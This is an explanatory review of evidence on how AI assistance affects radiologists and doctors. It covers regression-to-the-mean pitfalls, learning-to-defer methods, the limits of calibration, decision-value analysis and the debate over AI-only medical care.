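In the experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict which radiologists the AI would help, using data from 140 of the participants across 15 diagnostic tasks. They measured error as how far a radiologist's probability was from the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

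At the extremes, the AI increased one radiologist's error by 1.295 points and reduced another's by 1.440. Average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects are large enough to change how a radiologist compares with her colleagues. Ranked by actual gain, the top half of the radiologists improved by 0.47 points and the bottom half got worse by 0.36.

The researchers tried to reproduce that split using the radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools, but none came close. When they combined all three, the half they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09.

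The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's figure, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, seeing it increased their error by 17 points. The radiologists evidently couldn't always tell when the AI was badly wrong.

### Why weak readers seem to gain most

Regression to the mean made it look as though the least accurate radiologists, who have the most room to improve, gained the most from the AI. When Yu and colleagues compared each radiologist's error without the AI to her improvement with it, radiologists appeared to gain an extra 0.357 points from the AI for each extra point of error.

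Suppose two radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on either. On a short test without the AI, one is unlucky and has an average error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an average error of 8. On the next test, with the AI, both can expect an average error of about 10. The AI then seems to have reduced the first radiologist's error by two points and increased the second's by two.

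In symbols, let u be a radiologist's true error without the AI, a her true error with it, and e the chance error in measuring u. The measured gain is u + e − a and the measured error is u + e, so the same e appears in both. The slope of a line relating them is

[Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)].

If the true gain, u − a, is unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive. For example, if chance accounts for 30% of the variation in measured error, the slope is 0.3 even though weak and strong radiologists benefit equally.

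The remedy is split sampling, which means measuring skill and gain on different cases. Yu and colleagues took one case at a time to measure the gain, and used the radiologist's other cases to measure her skill. Bad luck on one case then no longer affects both figures. They sorted the results into five bands by error without the AI:

| Error without the AI | Apparent gain, same cases | Gain, separate cases |
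|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Fourth | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

With separate cases, the slope was no longer significantly different from zero. The radiologists who were best without the AI also tended to be best with it, so a hospital that wants accurate assisted readings should still look for radiologists who read well without it.

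Less accurate radiologists may still benefit slightly more from seeing the AI's predictions. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists with split sampling, scoring each answer as right or wrong. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Martin then added a measure of calibration, the gap between how sure a radiologist was on average and how often she was right. Radiologists one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues.

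These figures imply that accuracy and calibration have a correlation of about 0.7, so for most radiologists their effects work in opposite directions. The model predicts a gain of about 0.3 points for someone one standard deviation above average on both, and 0.7 points for someone one standard deviation below on both. The largest predicted gain, about 1.7 points, is for a radiologist who is less accurate than average but has a good idea of how often she is wrong. These results are tentative, because neither association was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the one for calibration disappeared when calibration was measured in two other ways.

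Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to the AI before deciding whether to give it to her. The test would have to be long, because the gain on a single patient has a standard deviation of 9.4 points in Martin's data. To estimate her own average gain to within one point, a radiologist would have to read images from roughly 340 patients both with and without the AI, and that margin of error would still be twice the average gain.

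### What more recent reading studies change

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to AI assistance for radiologists. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), all 13 readers found more of the abnormalities with the AI, by 18 to 66 percentage points, and ten of them also raised fewer false alarms. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports a higher AUC with the AI for all six readers, though the improvement was significant for only three. So the average effect of AI assistance is not always zero. The readers in the fetal ultrasound study had far more room to improve, because their AUC without the AI was only 0.69.

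But the assisted readers often remained less accurate than the AI alone. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, tested six radiologists on cloudy areas and lumps in the lungs, using CT scans to establish the right answers. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, tested 18 people, from certified radiologists to radiographers in their first year, on collapsed lungs. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) covers breast screening. The AUCs were:

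| Task and readers | Readers alone | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacities, radiologists (Tomiyama and colleagues) | 0.773 | 0.799 | 0.858 |
| Mammograms, radiologists (*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making*) | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.859 |
| Collapsed lung, certified radiologists (Ho and colleagues) | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Collapsed lung, junior radiographers (Ho and colleagues) | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.965 |

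Like the radiologists in Agarwal's study, the mammography readers had information that they failed to combine with the AI's. Merging their answers with the AI's gave an AUC of 0.884, better than the AI alone. A later section discusses pooled evidence on human-AI teams, which covers many more tasks.

A higher AUC is not enough to justify letting the AI decide alone. At the more sensitive of its two settings, the AI tested by Tomiyama and colleagues raised a false alarm for 61% of patients without lung opacities, compared with 48% for the radiologists it assisted. Readers in the collapsed-lung study also had no access to clinical information, which would have helped them add more to the AI's predictions.

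Some radiologists seem to use an AI's predictions to dismiss their own false alarms but not to find what they missed. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on X-rays of children with a possible bowel blockage. With the AI, they correctly cleared 93% of the children without a blockage, up from 77%. But they found only 48% of the blockages, compared with 50% without the AI and 82% for the AI alone.

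### Does experience matter after all?

In the collapsed-lung study, the AI raised the junior radiographers' AUC by 0.23 and the certified radiologists' by only 0.025. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this difference, because Ho and colleagues grouped people by their jobs, not by their test scores. Everyone read the X-rays first without the AI and then with it a month later, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of such a large difference between the groups.

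The pattern is less clear elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies and found that AI raised the share of fractures detected by 21 percentage points for junior doctors and 10 points for senior doctors. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the gain for senior doctors could be anywhere from −2 to 23 points, and a simple comparison of the two estimates doesn't rule out that the difference is due to chance. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), senior residents gained 8.7 points in sensitivity, more than either junior residents (4.7) or consultants (2.0). *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a review of studies on lung nodules, found only one study with separate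 results for senior readers and warns against concluding that junior readers benefit more.

Studies that report results for each reader often measure skill and gain on the same cases, which is the mistake that Yu and colleagues warn about. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026) gives these AUCs for five readers:

| Reader | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
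|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.884 | 0.925 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.938 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.815 | 0.884 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.791 | 0.951 | 0.160 |

The weakest reader gained most, and regression to the mean must account for some of that. Judging by the margins of error on the scores without AI, chance alone would produce a slope less than a third as steep as the observed one. The rest of the slope may reflect a real effect, but it depends heavily on one reader.

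These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who studied only qualified radiologists. A trainee or radiographer who is new to a task can reasonably expect more help from a good AI than a specialist can. But a qualified radiologist can't tell from her years of experience whether she will gain more than another qualified radiologist.

### Learning on the job

The radiologists in these studies had little time to get used to the AI, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US hospital system after it introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The researchers can't yet tell which, because they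 haven't measured how the AI affected the accuracy of the diagnoses. Patients' death rates stayed about the same.

Large differences between radiologists remained even after five years. Some still rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Experience again had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI. The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to view it. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts and those who did it for 45% both agreed with the AI 81% of the time, while those in between agreed 91% of the time. A hospital therefore can't tell from a radiologist's agreement rate whether she is checking the AI's findings carefully or barely looking at them.

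## Picking out the cases in which a human adds something

Radiologists often have information that an AI lacks, but showing them the AI's predictions doesn't reliably help them use that information. A hospital could instead divide the cases between the radiologists and the AI, if someone can tell in advance in which cases a radiologist will improve the result. This section is about people who choose for themselves when to defer, such as an emergency doctor who could follow a risk score for every patient or make some of the decisions herself.

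### Testing whether doctors know more than a score

Experts can have useful information that an algorithm lacks and still be less accurate than the algorithm, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether they have such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more direct test and applies it to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. An emergency doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of how dangerous such bleeding is, runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and two blood tests. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

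The researchers called a case serious if the patient needed urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of cases were serious. The doctors' decisions compare with simple cut-offs on the score as follows:

| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other cases sent home |
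|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choices | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but it would send home more than a quarter of the serious cases, which no hospital would accept. Admitting everyone who scores above 2 looks more attractive. It is 11 points more accurate than the doctors and misses 3% of serious cases, compared with their 1%.

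To find out whether the doctors nevertheless knew something that the score leaves out, Alur and colleagues did the following:

1. Pair up patients for whom all nine facts are the same.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the resulting data, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
4. See how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

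If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping would make no difference on average. A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two cases was serious. Of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 were like this, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the right patient, a result that would almost never occur by chance.

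So no algorithm that uses only those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out. An algorithm with access to a medication list could use that too, so the result doesn't show that the doctors knew things no algorithm could learn.

The definition of a serious case may also make the doctors seem to know more than they did. Only admitted patients can receive urgent hospital treatment, so if a doctor sends home someone who then recovers, the discharge counts as correct even if a specialist would have treated that patient after admission. Alur and colleagues point out that they could see whether discharged patients came back, and that one doctor decides on admission and another on treatment. Both facts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

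A single doctor couldn't run this test on her own record. Even if she had seen 100 such patients and could find an identical partner for each, she would expect only about two informative pairs.

### Which cases?

The test shows that doctors know something useful about some patients, but it doesn't identify those patients. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups so that patients in each group had identical values for the nine inputs. The groups averaged about four patients each. Testing every group separately at the usual 5% level could produce about 33 false discoveries, and after correcting for this, there is too little data to say much about any one group.

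Larger groups are easier to study. When the researchers grouped patients by their total score, the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below the cut-off of 2. But two patients with the same total can differ in ways that a better algorithm would account for, so this shows only that the doctors add something to this particular score.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a compromise. They choose a family of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use and look for groups of cases that all of those algorithms find hard to tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every algorithm f in the family,

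|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, people for whom an algorithm predicts a higher risk are hardly more likely to be ill. If a doctor's answers still predict who is ill, she is adding something that none of the algorithms can. For the bleeding patients, the follow-up study used the family of all decision trees up to three levels deep. This reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, which are large enough to study.

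The X-ray study used 500 chest X-rays, three radiologists, and eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition. The task was to spot atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists served as the right answer. Overall, there was no clear difference in performance between the radiologists and the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave the answer "yes" for the same 148 X-rays, or 29.6% of the total, so they could not separate the true cases in that group from the false alarms. The radiologists could, to some extent. Their published success rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, which gives these results:

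| | Collapsed lungs found (of 106) | False alarms cleared (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) | Chance of collapse after a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 | 72% | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 79% | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 78% | 59% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 74% | 47% |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists did better than every algorithm on these 148 X-rays. They measure performance by the correlation between answers and outcomes, and giving every X-ray the same answer scores zero. But two of the radiologists each got one more X-ray right than the algorithms did, and the third got nine fewer right, so a hospital would gain almost nothing by handing these X-rays to a radiologist.

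Within each group, Alur and colleagues recommend fitting a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the human's answer, instead of handing the decision to the human. With this formula, a "no" from Radiologist 1 becomes a 49% chance of collapse. They prove that the formula's average squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the family by at least four times the squared covariance between the human's answers and the outcomes, apart from a small allowance for α. Giving all 148 patients a 72% chance of collapse produces an error of 0.203, and using Radiologist 1's answers in the formula reduces it to 0.187.

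The results were similar for two of the four other conditions studied, and there was too little data to be sure about the remaining two. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they might have added more with access to the patients.

Sometimes human judgment adds information across all the cases, so there is no particular group to hand over to people. Alur and colleagues also looked at an experiment in which people saw photos of teams that had tried an escape room and guessed which ones had got out. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of people was right 67.3% of the time. But people's guesses helped to predict success within every group of photos that simple decision trees couldn't tell apart.

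### Learning to defer

A hospital can also train a system to decide for itself which cases to hand over, an approach called learning to defer. The basic rule is to give a case with features x to the human if

P(human is right | x) > P(system is right | x).

If the human's time is valuable, she should take a case only when she is more accurate than the system by some margin. If a hospital would accept five extra errors to save her from reading 100 cases, that margin is five percentage points, so a case on which she is 83% accurate and the system is 80% accurate should stay with the system.

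The system has to apply this rule before the human has looked at the case. It can learn that doctors do better with a certain kind of patient, but it can't detect that a particular patient has the equivalent of a broken leg if nothing in x reveals it.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, explain how the training works. The aim is to minimise the errors made by whoever decides each case. But training improves a model through many small adjustments, and a count of errors usually stays the same after a small adjustment, so it gives no guidance about which way to go. Researchers therefore replace it with a smoother penalty, such as

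(1 − s(x)) × (system's penalty) + s(x) × (human's penalty),

where s(x) lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the system becomes more inclined to hand the case over. The penalty is larger the less probability a forecast gave to what actually happened. Training adjusts the system's predictions and s(x) together, so the system can concentrate on the cases it will keep and do badly on those it will hand over. Finally, the designers use a separate set of cases to find the cut-off for s(x) that hands over as many cases as the staff have time for.

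For every training case, the designers need the features, the correct answer, and the human's answer. The human should have answered without seeing the system's prediction, and should have seen all kinds of cases, including the easy ones. Ordinary records often don't meet these requirements. A hospital that already uses AI may record only what doctors decided after seeing its prediction, and a court never learns what the defendants it jailed would have done if released. If many doctors supplied the answers, the system learns when to hand a case to a typical doctor, which may be the wrong choice for the doctor on duty.

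In many data sets, people supply the answers that are treated as correct, so those answers can contain human bias. Suppose most radiologists overlook a certain disease in young women. A majority vote of radiologists will then label many women who have the disease as healthy, and a radiologist who also misses it will be scored as correct. A system trained on these labels will learn to leave such cases to radiologists, even though they often misjudge them.

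The handoff can also change how well people perform. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of learning to defer on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed the condition of interest, air around the lung. When the systems handed over about 10% of all cases, they handed over 38% to 48% of those with the condition. This may be sensible, since a system has trained on fewer examples of rare conditions, but it gives people an unusual mix of cases.

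To test whether the mix of galaxies matters, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, all selected by a system for handing over to humans. People who saw equal numbers of each kind were right 75% of the time, compared with 65% when nine tenths of the galaxies were smooth and 66% when nine tenths were not.

People did worse on the more common kind of galaxy. They correctly classified 62% of smooth galaxies when most were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were. Studies of airport screening and mammography have found the opposite problem, in which people miss things because they are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that their participants expected an even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a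 long run of identical answers.

The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so the effect on radiologists could be smaller. Telling people what mix of cases to expect might also reduce the effect. But the result undermines the training's assumption that a person will be as accurate on the cases she receives as she was on similar cases in the training data.

Even with perfect training, either the human or the system decides each case, and the other's information goes unused. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with four equally likely diagnoses, where two yes-or-no facts together determine the right one. The system sees one fact and the doctor sees the other, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%, but anyone with both facts would always be right.

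One proposed system asks the human for information and then makes the prediction itself. In a test on about 4,400 chest X-rays, it did no better than learning to defer when the simulated expert gave only a yes or no. When the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about five points. However, each probability was the share of physicians, out of at least three, who had reported the condition, so some of the gain may come from consulting several people instead of one.

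### Why calibrated forecasts are not enough

Even if a doctor and a system both give calibrated probabilities, a hospital that averages them or follows whoever is more confident can end up less accurate than either party alone. Such rules would be much easier to use because they need no data on the pair's joint record. But the theorem by Peng and colleagues from the first section shows that a fixed rule that never does worse than the less accurate party must always give the same party's answer when neither is certain, apart from ties at exactly 50%.

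An example with 24 patients shows how averaging can fail:

| Patients | True state | Doctor's forecast of illness | System's forecast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | Ill | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | Healthy | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 7 | Ill | 70% | 100% | 85% |

Both parties are calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 40% chance of being ill, and two of them are. She gives ten patients a 70% chance, and seven are ill. The same is true of the system. Each is right about 19 of the 24 patients. But the average is above 50% for every patient, so the averaging rule treats all six healthy patients as ill and is right about only 18. Following the more confident party gives the same result.

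The proof constructs a population like this for any rule that sometimes departs from each party. If the rule sometimes departs from the doctor, there must be a pair of forecasts for which this happens. In the first half of the table, the pair is 40% and 70%, where the rule gives the answer "ill" and the doctor would say "healthy". The construction then has three steps:

1. Invent some patients who receive exactly this pair of forecasts, and make the rule wrong about all of them. Here they are the three healthy patients.
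2. Add patients whom the doctor can't distinguish from these, with the opposite outcome, until her forecast is calibrated. Two ill patients bring the share of illness to 40%.
3. Do the same for the system, which takes seven ill patients to reach 70%. Each party recognises with certainty the patients added for the other.

In this half, the rule and the system are each right about nine patients and the doctor is right about ten, so the rule is worse than the doctor and no better than the system. If the rule also sometimes departs from the system, the same steps produce a population in which it is worse than the system and no better than the doctor. In the combined population, the rule is worse than both the doctor and the system.

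The table also shows why joint data helps. Anyone with past records of both forecasts could see that whenever neither party is certain, the patient is healthy. A rule based on that pattern would be right about all 24 patients. The doctor and the system had all the necessary information between them, but no one could tell how to use it from their separate calibration alone. Combining judgments can also work when they are independent, as when many jurors reach their verdicts separately and the majority is more accurate than any one of them. But a doctor and an AI that look at the same X-ray are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

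Certainty is an exception because nothing the other party says can undermine it. If a calibrated system gives 100 patients a 100% chance of illness, all of them are ill, and so is everyone in any subgroup of them. If it gives them a 95% chance, five are healthy, and the doctor could disagree with the system about exactly those five, in which case following the system would be wrong in every disagreement.

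Peng and colleagues mention line calls in tennis and offside calls in football, which referees sometimes leave to a machine when its answer is certain. In medicine, a system's track record can rarely establish such certainty. Even after 300 correct answers in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The theorem shows that calibration can't guarantee that averaging will succeed, not that averaging usually fails. It applies only to yes-or-no answers. If the goal is a probability with a low squared error, the average of two forecasts is always at least as accurate as the worse one.

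### When information changes the decision

A hospital with good joint data can still send people the wrong cases if it picks the ones they know the most about. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that human knowledge is valuable only if it changes what someone does. They make this criticism of tests like those of Alur and colleagues, which measure whether human judgements improve predictions.

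Suppose a system estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. A doctor who examined her would raise this to 45% with probability 0.4, or lower it to 20% with probability 0.6. The doctor's two possible estimates average 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. If they averaged anything else, the system's forecast would already be wrong.

If a missed illness and a needless treatment are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is a 50% probability of illness. The probability stays below 50% whichever answer the doctor gives, so the patient goes untreated either way. The examination therefore has no value for this decision, even though it makes the forecast more accurate.

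Now suppose a missed illness causes 3 units of harm and a needless treatment causes 2. The threshold for treatment falls to 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%, so a finding of 45% changes the decision. At 45%, the expected harm is 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units if the patient is left untreated and 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 if she is treated. A finding of 45% therefore prevents 0.25 units of expected harm, while a finding of 20% prevents none because it doesn't change the decision. The examination has a 40% chance of producing the 45% finding, so it prevents 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 units on average. If the doctor could prevent more harm than that by spending the time on another patient, she should do so.

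Shah and colleagues call the saving boundary regret. Let a be the best action on the system's forecast alone, and let b be the probability of illness after the human has given her view. Then

boundary regret = (expected value of the best action at b) − (expected value of a at b).

They prove that the average boundary regret, over everything the human might say, equals the value of consulting her. This is a form of an older result in decision theory, and it holds because the human's possible revisions average out to the system's forecast. The expected value of sticking with a is therefore the same whether or not she speaks, so consulting her helps only when she changes the decision. In the example, her view has value only if the threshold is between 20% and 45%. It is most valuable at 30%, where the system's forecast leaves the choice evenly balanced.

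The same reasoning explains the disappointing result for the 148 X-rays. A "no" from Radiologist 2 lowers the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% to 59%, so if both errors are equally bad, the best answer is still "yes". A "no" from either of the other two radiologists brings the chance just below 50%, so following either one gets only one more X-ray right. If a false alarm were twice as bad as a missed case, the threshold for answering "yes" would rise to 67%, and a "no" from any of the three would change the decision.

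Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with an AI classifier, five radiologists and five conditions, which makes 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. For each pair, they estimated how much the radiologist's reading improved the forecast for each X-ray and how much boundary regret it had. They repeated this under three reward schemes:

| | Both errors equally bad | Missed case five times as bad | False alarm five times as bad |
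|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a "yes" | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| Average correlation between better forecasts and boundary regret | +0.48 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Pairs in which the radiologist ever changed the best decision | 25 | 25 | 7 |
| Strongest disagreements (top tenth) with no decision value | 11% | 28% | 97% |

Every column used the same radiologists' readings and the same AI forecasts. When false alarms were five times as bad, the AI's forecast rarely reached the threshold for a "yes", and the radiologists rarely moved the probability across it. Even when a radiologist strongly disagreed with the AI, her view almost never changed the best decision.

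The negative correlations are less secure than the general pattern. The last one comes from only seven pairs, which share the same X-rays. When the researchers added three more radiologists and five more versions of the classifier, the correlations became +0.47, +0.20 and −0.06. The link between how informative a reading is and how much it improves decisions therefore weakens as the threshold moves, but there is little evidence that more informative readings become less valuable.

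They also compared ways to choose which 10% of X-rays a radiologist should review. The gains below are in units of the less serious error, per 100 X-rays:

| How to choose the X-rays | Both errors equally bad | Missed case five times as bad | False alarm five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 8.8 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| AI's forecast closest to the threshold | 7.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
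| Greatest expected improvement in the forecast | 4.6 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Learning to defer | 2.9 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| At random | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

Learning to defer did worse than random choice in the first column, mostly because of the simple model used to implement it. A small decision tree trained for the same purpose gained 8.0. Choosing the X-rays closest to the threshold also did well throughout, and it needs no data on the radiologists, so a hospital without joint records could start with that method.

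We can't infer much from the size of these gains about a system that is better than people on average. When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, reviewing ten randomly chosen X-rays led to about four extra correct decisions, so this classifier must often have been wrong where the revised forecast was right. A better AI would make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to find. Some of the improvement may also not come from the radiologists, because the formula that combined their readings with the AI's forecasts was fitted to the correct answers and so could also correct errors in the AI's calibration.

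A hospital also has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it chooses the cases. Shah and colleagues ranked the X-rays once as if both errors were equally bad and once as if a missed case were five times as bad. When there was time to review up to 20% of the X-rays, the two rankings selected none of the same ones.

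## Medical chatbots, doctors and patients

A hospital can collect the records it needs to divide cases between its doctors and an AI. A patient at home with chest pain who is using a chatbot has no such records, but she faces a similar choice. She can follow the chatbot's advice, see a doctor, or consult both and decide whom to believe if they disagree. In this section, the person deciding whether to defer is the patient, and the decision is about her own care.

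In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that patients like her may soon do best with AI alone. Their essay is about "cognitive" care, which means interviewing patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests and treatments, and managing chronic diseases, but not surgery or other physical procedures. They think AI alone will probably do this work better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that they expect AI to be ready for some, "maybe many", of these tasks by 2030.

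### The evidence for AI alone

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the main comparisons in the essay:

| Task | What the study measured | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | Interviews rated favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint (159 simulated consultations) | 97% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Complex cases in which the first diagnosis named was right | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
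| Choosing tests | Right diagnoses in 56 hard cases on a limited budget | About four times as many, at 19% lower cost | – |
| Managing diabetes | Median time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The interviews are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The patients were actors, and both the doctors and AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, had to interview them by typed chat, which is not how doctors normally interview patients. AMIE's ratings were also lower for some parts of the interview. Expert doctors rated its family history-taking favourably in only 50% of cases, against 21% for the doctors it was compared with, so a patient whose illness runs in the family shouldn't assume that AMIE will ask about it.

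Only the diabetes trial in this table followed real patients. Those who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the right dose much faster than those in ordinary care. Patients benefit whatever the reason, but the assistant's advantage probably has as much to do with how often they can talk to it as with the quality of its judgement.

The best evidence on treatment comes from a study of 461 real online visits. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply to critics in which Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler describe the study. An AI interviewed each patient by structured chat and recommended a treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient and made their own recommendation. The doctors' recommendations were worse on average than the AI's.

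Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes some limits of the study. The patients mostly had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and the doctors who scored the recommendations were not blinded. The AI was also not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, so its good average covers only the other 79%. That is fine for a patient whose system makes no recommendation when its confidence is low, because she then knows to rely on the doctor. But a general chatbot that answers everyone doesn't give her that signal.

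### The doctors' reply

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), rejects the essay's conclusion, objecting that some of the studies it relies on are simulations and that others contradict it (Landymore 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). He told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. In November he added a more useful standard, saying that health systems should judge AI by whether patients have better outcomes (Southwick 2026, *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*).

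Whyte is right about the simulations, and Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Whyte is also right to ask for evidence about outcomes, but the same standard applies to the doctor-led care he prefers. A patient with chest pain needs to know which option gives her the better chance, and she can't learn that from the fact that most people would choose the doctor.

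Both sides have something to gain. The AMA represents doctors. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a company that his son and co-author Neal Khosla runs. But Vinod Khosla's interests don't all favour AI alone, since he discloses in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* an investment in a start-up whose doctors supervise AI assistants.

The essay also mentions exceptions from a few recent studies, in which doctors alone matched or beat AI, for example in diagnosing an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, and in cases with atypical features. The second exception is hard for a patient to use because she usually can't tell that her symptoms are atypical until somebody has worked out what is causing them.

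### Which cases and which doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed doctors by one of the largest margins of any AI. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports the results, which appeared in *Science* in October. The system diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% with them.

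*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the test works. Microsoft took 304 consecutive cases from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers, and makes up plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention. Another language model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis marked 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be much the same as with the true diagnosis.

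The marking seems sound. Microsoft's own doctors independently marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model about only five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. The choice of doctors for the comparison matters more. Letting them use reference materials reduced the gap from 61 points to 47, but they were generalists and still worked without colleagues. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, cites an objection from TechCrunch that specialists or teams of doctors handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. The comparison is therefore more informative about the first doctor a patient sees than about the specialist or team she would eventually reach.

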